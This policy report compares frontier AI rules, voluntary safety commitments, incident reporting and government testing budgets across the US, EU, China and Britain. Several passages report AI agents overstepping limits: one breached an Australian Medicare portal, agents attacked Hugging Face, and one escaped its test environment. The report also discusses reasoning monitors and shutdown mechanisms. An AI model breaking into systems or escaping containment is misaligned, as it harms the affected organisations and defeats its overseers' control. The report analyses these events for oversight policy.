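| By 12 August | OpenAI records the Medicare breach after reviewing old test and training runs |
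| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |

On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was explaining the risks of AI agents to Australian businesses. An agent had broken into a government system five weeks earlier, but nobody in the government or at OpenAI knew yet. After finding the breach in its records, OpenAI took another four weeks to send the email. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

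Australia caused some of the delay itself, because the government checked the mailbox only once a day and the news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. According to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), ministers were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. Albanese ordered an inquiry into whether OpenAI had committed a crime and why the security agencies had missed the breach. He said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the company's procedures "were not up to scratch" (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

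American and European law might not have helped Australia. The Medicare breach caused no reported injury and no damage near $1 billion, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report. Even for a reportable incident, the law names only American bodies that California may pass the information to: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The AI Act requires reports to the AI Office, not to the Australian government. A country in Australia's position therefore needs its own reporting law, or an agreement with a government that has one, as well as people who read the messages it receives.

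### The rules side by side

The American column of this table covers the state frontier laws, because no federal law sets comparable duties.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | A generative AI service for the public that could influence opinion |
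| Duties before release | Publish a safety framework and a transparency report | Notify the Commission, test the model and reduce systemic risks | Test the service's answers and complete a filing |
| Incident reporting | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois from 2027 | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for the main cases in the Code | The generative AI measures don't cover internal testing; general cybersecurity law may apply |
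| Power to stop a model | None in the frontier laws; a court may order changes under older laws | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The CAC can hold back a filing or suspend a service |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No fine in the generative AI measures; other laws set the amount |

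### How much would a fine deter?

Take a developer with a yearly turnover of $20 billion. The maximum EU fine would be

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million,

or about 11 days of turnover. A $1 million fine in California would be

$1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.00005, or 0.005%,

which the company takes in every 26 minutes. A $3 million fine for a later violation in New York or Illinois would be 0.015%.

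The penalty under the older law that Bonta is using depends on how a court counts violations. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. If it instead counted each of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack, the total would be $88 million.

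If the Commission had a 1% chance of finding and proving a breach, the maximum EU fine would amount to an expected penalty of $6 million. A 25% chance would raise the expected penalty to $150 million without any change in the law.

Detection was poor in all the incidents described here, and no regulator found any of them. Hugging Face caught the attack on its own systems, outside researchers found the wiki, and OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its own records. A heavy fine could make detection worse, because a company that expects to pay for every incident it finds has a reason not to search. Lawmakers can counter this by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself.

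Better monitoring might have done more than a larger fine. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. Küsters is more sceptical and warns that real alarms are hard to pick out among millions of records. But even an imperfect monitor would have been an improvement, because OpenAI was not running one on these tests.

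The power to halt sales can be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If the developer made a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a complete ban there would cost it about $11 million a day in revenue, and after 55 days the loss would exceed the maximum fine. The threat of a ban is also useful when a company can easily afford the fine.

A ban on sales would not have directly affected the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell it. OpenAI deactivated that model itself. To stop an agent during a test, somebody has to act within minutes, and no regulator can work that fast. According to California's complaint, even OpenAI was slow in a later case, on 20 September, when its systems detected an escaped agent within minutes but the training run went on for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A law can require developers to have a reliable way to shut a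 model down. SB 1047 would have required this, but SB 53 does not.

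## Do voluntary commitments change what companies do?

Voluntary commitments have changed what frontier developers publish about safety and, in a few cases, which safeguards they use. They have been much less effective at making companies keep promises that could delay a model. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise of that kind, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

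### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, with help from outside testers, and to share what they learned about risks with the government and one another. They also promised to protect unreleased weights from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. The other three commitments covered public reporting, research on harms to society, and the use of AI on problems such as climate change.

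Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the White House created no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done.

The next commitments came from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. California's SB 53 also requires a framework but doesn't require a company to stop at any particular level of risk, so the Seoul promise was stricter on paper, although the companies chose their own thresholds.

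By the time of the Paris AI summit, governments were more interested in investment. Organisations that wanted to present company safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed their own commitments through an industry alliance linked to CAICT, a government think tank. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, be more open about what their models can do, and research frontier risks. These promises are formally as voluntary as the American ones. Chinese companies may still take them more seriously, because the government that encourages them can also delay the release of a company's next chatbot, but there is little public evidence for or against this.

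The testing agreements with CAISI are narrower. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government scientists can test the companies' models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing without safeguards is useful because a filter can hide an ability that someone who stole the weights could use.

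The Commerce Department announced these agreements on 5 May and had removed the details from its website by 11 May. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The deletion took away an official description of what the companies had agreed to, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a company hands over less than it promised. It doesn't show that the tests stopped.

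### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the latest round of voluntary commitments, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers internal testing, which most of the laws cover poorly and which is when the summer's break-ins happened.

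The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that lets no outsiders test its models today could plausibly argue that it is already keeping this promise.

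*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI) and four civil society groups. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. The declaration was still open to new signatories.

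*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. xAI and Chinese developers are not listed as signatories either. Several of the companies best able to train a frontier model therefore made no commitment in Paris.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa did not object to its contents, but told Global News that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). Studies of earlier commitments have found more mixed results.

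### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point if the researchers found enough evidence, in documents it had published by the end of 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every case separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480, nearly a quarter. The whole team settled those disagreements by discussion.

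The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Scores varied widely between commitments. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies without models that generate sound or images got the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements.

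The lowest average was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The higher figure can't be right. Five companies scored above zero and none of them got more than 66.7%, so the average could be at most

(5 × 66.7%) ÷ 16 = 20.8%.

A company can keep a commitment and still score zero without published evidence. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. A company can also earn a point while safety problems remain. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some detection of child sexual exploitation.

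The scores also can't show how much the commitments achieved, because companies might have done the same things without them. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they have done to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. The Paris Call includes no such deadline.

### How strong are the frameworks?

The clearest effect of the Seoul summit was that more companies published safety frameworks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before it. By late 2025 there were 12 frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Some companies might have written one anyway, but the summit gave them a specific task and a deadline. At least four of the original 16 signatories still had not published one, and none of the 12 frameworks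 came from a Chinese company.

Stelling and colleagues scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got the highest score, 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make their frameworks much stronger just by adopting each other's practices.

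| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with the best existing practices |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Assigning responsibility and oversight | 20% | 75% |

The largest gap is in oversight, where companies could most easily borrow from other industries. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. All 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Many frameworks also left the biggest decisions open, using phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development. The phrase "where appropriate" in the Paris Call leaves similar room for discretion.

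These percentages are hard to compare with those for the White House commitments. Anthropic scored 80% in one study and 34% in the other because the first measured whether companies had shown that they kept fairly mild promises, while the second measured whether their promises met a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and they acknowledge that practice may differ. They worked at SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger rules, and another evaluator might have chosen easier criteria. But they published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so companies can dispute individual ones.

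Neither study measured whether a model was less likely to cause harm. To do that, researchers would need access to the companies' security systems, test results and records of incidents.

### How the frameworks changed in 2025 and 2026

The companies have revised their frameworks several times, in both directions.

| Date | Company | Change | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser |
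| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard must withstand | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Adds risks from manipulation and from models that interfere with attempts to shut them down | Tighter |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops the pledge to pause, but adds public safety goals and regular risk reports | Mixed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Lets the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
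| July 2026 | Anthropic | Shows unredacted risk reports to at least 200 staff instead of everyone with regular clearance, but must disclose when it redacts the public version | Mixed |

Anthropic's changes in May 2025 illustrate how a promise can affect a company's conduct and also weaken under pressure. Its policy required stronger protections, known as ASL-3, once a model might significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with these protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The protections included filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic might have added them without a written policy, but the policy had set out in advance what to do, and staff had spent months preparing.

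Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with the skill to steal the weights. In the changelog of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic argues that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past its filters, and that few employees would be capable of such a theft. This is a reasonable argument about that danger, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it, and no outsider had to approve the change.

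The February 2026 revision was much larger. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

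Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some of them had concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. They saw little reason to trust other companies' promises if the company best known for making them could withdraw one when it became inconvenient.

A board member defended the revision, arguing for flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A promise that a company doesn't expect to keep can mislead the public. The new policy also gives outsiders more to examine. When Anthropic submits a risk report to outside review, the reviewers see it with almost nothing removed and can publish their disagreements. Another outside party will check about once a year whether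 the company has followed its own procedures. But these reviewers can only criticise a decision to go ahead, whereas the old pledge would have required the company to stop.

### Do companies that keep their promises lose ground?

Anthropic said it dropped the pledge because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

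In an invented example, two companies each have a model ready, and each needs three more months to finish its safeguards. The table shows what the first company gains or loses.

| First company's choice | If the other company waits | If the other company releases |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | Loses $50 million | Loses $200 million |
| Releases | Gains $150 million | Loses $100 million |

Each company does better by releasing whatever the other does, because it takes the other's customers if the other waits and keeps its own if the other releases. So both release, and each loses $100 million through the greater chance of a serious accident, although both would have been better off waiting. A promise doesn't change these figures unless breaking it costs something. In this example, an expected penalty of more than $200 million would make waiting the better choice whatever the other company did.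 SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference.

Other companies seem to reason similarly. OpenAI's April 2025 clause allows it to change its commitments in response to a less careful rival, although it promised to announce any change and remain more protective than that rival. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no company could slow down alone without regulation.

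But this explanation is mostly evidence of what companies believe, or find useful to say. A company that wanted to move faster for ordinary commercial reasons would give the same one. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". No frontier developer is known to have paused for safety and then lost its place to a rival that didn't pause.

The White House scores don't support the simplest version of the argument either. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. These were some of the strongest companies, so keeping their promises to this extent had not obviously ruined them. But they could also afford more safety staff and better documentation, and most of the promises were easy to keep compared with a three-month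 delay. The scores are therefore weak evidence about whether a company could withstand a pause.

Competition also doesn't explain why companies neglected some of the easier promises. Half of the 16 companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Keeping these promises wouldn't have given rivals much of a lead. Companies more likely neglected them because the wording was vague and nobody checked whether they kept them.

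Anthropic now tries to solve the problem with conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that case, it promises to match or exceed their protections. In the example, two companies that each promised to wait if the other did could both avoid the worse result. But each would need to know what the other was doing, and frontier developers keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether the conditions apply.

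### When a promise becomes a legal duty

A careful company can lose ground to its rivals, but a law can solve this by requiring the same of them, and several promises have led to laws. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic chose to write a framework in 2023, 16 companies promised to write them in 2024, and California has required large developers to write them since January 2026. In Europe, signatories of the Code of Practice must also send theirs to the AI Office.

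The voluntary stage probably made these laws easier to pass. Companies already wrote such documents, so the industry could not easily argue that the task was impossible. Legislators could also copy methods that companies had tried.

The laws adopted only some parts of the promises. California did not require companies to keep the Seoul promise not to deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk. Its law, SB 53, also lets a company remove a pledge from its framework before the pledge becomes burdensome. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It cited competition, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. But any company that faces fines for breaking its own framework has a new reason to promise less.

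Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says it addresses the requirements of California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. California may therefore find it harder to enforce a promise made only in the voluntary policy.

Voluntary commitments sometimes outlast legal requirements. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement for AI companies in January 2025, but nobody revoked the companies' 2023 promise to share safety information with the government. The testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived the change of president, and CAISI later added three more companies. A voluntary scheme can suit a government that doesn't want to regulate, but the companies then decide how much the government sees.

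### Are voluntary schemes better at keeping up?

The best argument for leaving some of this to companies is that they can correct a mistake within weeks. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. It has repeatedly had to redefine the point at which AI begins to dramatically speed up AI research, and admits that this threshold has been hard to apply. If a legislature had written the first definition into law, companies might have spent years testing for the wrong thing. The EU's compute threshold, by comparison, was the same in July 2026 as when the AI Act passed in 2024.

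Companies can relax a voluntary requirement after failing to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline (Anthropic 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The delay probably did no harm, and the company deserves some credit for reporting it. But a company that missed a regulator's deadline could not have doubled the time allowed on its own.

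Voluntary commitments also lose some of their speed advantage when companies have to agree with one another. The Paris Call came less than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, which is quick for an international declaration, but this was partly because its signatories left the common evaluation framework, the incident categories and the possible cooperation mechanism for later.

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why. Outsiders could not easily tell whether those companies had learned something or had just lowered their standards. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring companies to publish a justification for each revision. Outsiders can then challenge the reasoning, but the requirement doesn't let the state reject the change.

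## What do governments spend on safety, and can they check what companies say?

A government can use a safety framework or an incident report only if it employs people who can judge it. CAISI, the main US office for testing frontier models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute gets about nine times as much each year but has no power over developers. The EU's AI Office has legal powers and a safety unit of roughly 40 people. China's closest equivalent had no staff or budget of its own in late 2025. All four depend heavily on what developers tell them.

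### CAISI

CAISI's funding has not grown with its work. Its $10 million budget was the same as in the previous two fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress told NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026. Up to $10 million of that was for CAISI, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*.

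The Trump administration has requested $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, up from its current budget of $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's overall budget by 28%, excluding projects that members of Congress had added.

Some members of Congress want to spend more. A House bill to establish CAISI in law would authorise $20 million a year, and the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte, who sponsored both, told a hearing in July that the office would need close to the higher figure. But an authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law, and it often provides less.

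CAISI also has political problems that a larger budget would not solve. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out Trump's new executive order. The reports worried Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, who wrote to two White House officials about them (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). If CAISI can't publish its evaluations, they may still help security agencies, but customers and state attorneys general won't learn anything from them.

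CAISI's budget understates what the US government can do, because other agencies test models too. Since April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The cost of this work is not public.

### The AI Office

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 people, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit's staff at 36 in late July. Days later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*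 (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The trade publication Forkast put the total after this expansion at about 165. Adding 38 to Virkkunen's figure gives at least 178, so Forkast probably started from an older headcount.

About ten companies received the Office's safety questions in August. A unit of 36 has fewer than four people per company, and they also have to read incident reports, run evaluations and deal with whistleblowers. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units need a combined staff of at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare.

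Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explained in autumn 2025 why the Office found it hard to recruit. Advertised salaries ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. This is good pay for an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. The Office can hire only EU citizens and is under informal pressure to balance nationalities. Hiring takes months, and some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn. By August 2026 the European Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford.

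### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) began in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT. Its Chinese name includes the word for "network", and it uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and advised the government.

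CnAISDA does not test models itself, but several of its members do, sometimes for dangerous chemical knowledge as well as for political content. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025), CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website in October 2025. An official at the economic planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backed it, although the exact relationship was unclear.

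A network could start quickly, and it let Beijing avoid choosing among rival institutions. Headcount also doesn't measure the influence of the network's leaders, who include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. But no single Chinese body clearly has the job of testing frontier models for severe risks.

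### The British yardstick

The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate used in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The newspaper compares CAISI's $10 million with £360 million for the British institute, but the British figure appears to be total backing over several years. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). This may also cover several years, so it can't simply be added to the annual £66 million.

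The institute employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. The New York Times gives a total of roughly 100, which probably counts only the technical staff. These staff can earn up to £145,000, more than the AI Office offers, and the institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office staff moved to the institute in 2025.

It has used this money to find major safety gaps in every leading model its testers examined. They took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. It was also the only government body outside the United States to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model by the time it published its findings, six days after Anthropic announced the model. CAISI could probably do much more with a budget that would still be tiny by the industry's standards.

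| Body | Latest funding figure | Staff | Can it compel a developer to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No total in NIST's June budget presentation | No |
| AI Office | €46.5 million, reported in 2025 | More than 140 before the summer expansion | Yes, since August 2026 |
| CnAISDA | No budget of its own in October 2025 | No dedicated staff in October 2025 | No |
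| AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About 250 in August 2025 | No |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The AI Office also writes guidance, promotes AI and supervises some finished products, so most of its money does not go to testing frontier models.

### Research grants and money for faster development

Public grants for safety research are even harder to compare. The British institute says it can offer more than £15 million. In the United States, the $55 million for NIST covers AI measurement and standards of all kinds, and nobody publishes how much of it concerns severe risks. No comparable totals exist for the EU or China, where safety grants are usually part of larger research programmes.

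The missing Chinese figure matters because the state has to pay for most of this work. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety research in China has almost no funding. China has 539 billionaires, but the law puts charities under the Communist Party's leadership and makes it hard for donors to support independent organisations. Chinese researchers who can't get a government grant usually can't turn to a private donor, as American and British researchers may be able to.

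Governments spend much more on getting AI developed and used than on safety. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*), 500 times CAISI's annual budget. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres in 2025, and China set up a state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan the same year. Britain's main research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That is £400 million a year, six times the institute's budget.

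Not all of this spending makes AI more dangerous. A grant for using AI to read brain scans has little effect on whether a frontier model escapes its developer's control, and some of the money pays for research that makes models more reliable. Britain's autumn 2026 budget also included more for AI security than for building up British AI companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the trade association techUK, lists more than £415 million for the first and £140 million for the second. But most of the security money is for watching for new diseases and defending computer networks. Only the institute's £120 million pays mainly for studying the models themselves.

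The same budget shows how much governments rely on the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is putting in. Providing the credits probably costs the companies far less than the list price. The credits could be very useful to biologists, but a laboratory that depends on them has less freedom to criticise the companies.

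### What a spending ratio can show

The $100 million a year in the June draft would come to $300 million over three years. Fortune reported in October that AI capital spending for 2026 had reached $828 billion. Dividing one by the other gives

$300 million ÷ $828 billion = 0.036%,

or $1 for every $2,760. But this sets three years of public money against one year of private money. For a single year the ratio is

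$100 million ÷ $828 billion = 0.012%,

or $1 for every $8,280. With the $10 million that CAISI actually received in 2026, it is $1 for every $82,800.

Cost is a weak reason for keeping CAISI small, because a charge of about 0.01% on this spending would pay for the office at ten times its present size. The ratio also helps explain why the government loses the competition for staff.

Companies' capital spending does not show how much testing is enough. It pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, and building a second data centre does not make a company's model harder to test. It also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams. A more useful measure would be the share of important new models that CAISI can test thoroughly before release and again after each major change, but CAISI does not publish that figure.

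### What the developer knows and the regulator doesn't

A developer's staff work with a model for months before anyone outside sees it, and they have the training records, the failed tests and the logs of strange behaviour. A government tester may get a nearly finished version for a few weeks. The New York Times reports that researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute are not told how the top models are trained, while the institute itself says companies give it "privileged access to their development approaches". Both could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret.

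The public knows least about Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers up to September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, including nine published by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The companies may have run other tests privately, and many of the releases were probably minor versions. But no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

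Chinese officials may know more about AI incidents than companies have made public. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* cites 2025 rules that require serious cybersecurity incidents to be reported to the authorities, but not to the public. Some Chinese laboratories have described smaller problems in technical papers, such as agents that crashed internal systems, but none has disclosed an agent breaking out of a properly secured test environment.

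Tests also go out of date. The British institute uses a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. By spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. Once every new model can do that, officials can't use the test to tell which one is more dangerous, and they need a harder test. If they publish the new test, developers can train their models on it, but if they keep it secret, outsiders can't judge whether it is any good. Trump's June order keeps its main cybersecurity benchmark secret, partly because a public threshold could reveal what the government itself can do.

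Compute thresholds also miss what a company gains by running a finished model more often. Suppose a model just below a threshold has a 5% chance of breaking into a particular network on one attempt. Its owner runs it 64 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁶⁴ = 96%.

The 63 extra attempts don't count as training compute, so by that measure the model is no more powerful than before. Real attempts are less independent than assumed here, since a model often repeats the same mistake, but extra attempts still help. The Commission can still designate such a model, but only if it finds out what the model can do.

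### Skill without authority

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the United States and China, in which the people who understand frontier models best often have no power over them and the agencies that do have power can't evaluate them.

CAISI can recommend changes but can't order any. The June order lets national security agencies examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees. Other parts of the government have stronger powers. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, because it feared that hostile users would get past the model's safeguards. But export law controls who may use a technology, so it does little about a model that is dangerous even when only its developer uses it.

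In China, the CAC can keep a chatbot off the market, but its expertise is in content regulation. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory can run tests more relevant to advanced AI risk, but they can't stop a release. Britain also has the skill to run such tests but has no authority over the companies.

The EU comes closest to having both in one office, at least for general-purpose models. Most other uses of AI are the responsibility of national authorities, which member states have been slow to set up. Many of the 27 governments missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming theirs, though the exact number depends on whether it includes those that had announced an authority but not yet passed the law giving it powers. A year later, the European Commission was still warning that enforcement would depend on member states properly designating their authorities and giving them enough resources.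 These delays do not weaken the rules for frontier developers, because only the AI Office enforces those, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). They matter more when a hospital or a power company uses a model badly.

Governments may have reason to keep technical testing separate from legal enforcement. A developer may show more to a scientific partner than to an office that can fine it, and the British institute got access to Mythos without any legal power. Some American critics see even voluntary review as the start of a licensing system, which could slow every new model because of a few dangerous ones. But a company that finds the tests inconvenient can end a voluntary partner's access, even though the tests matter most at that point.

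### Outside auditors

Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028, and several bills in Congress propose similar requirements. Private auditors can pay staff more than a government can, and one firm could check several developers against the same standard.

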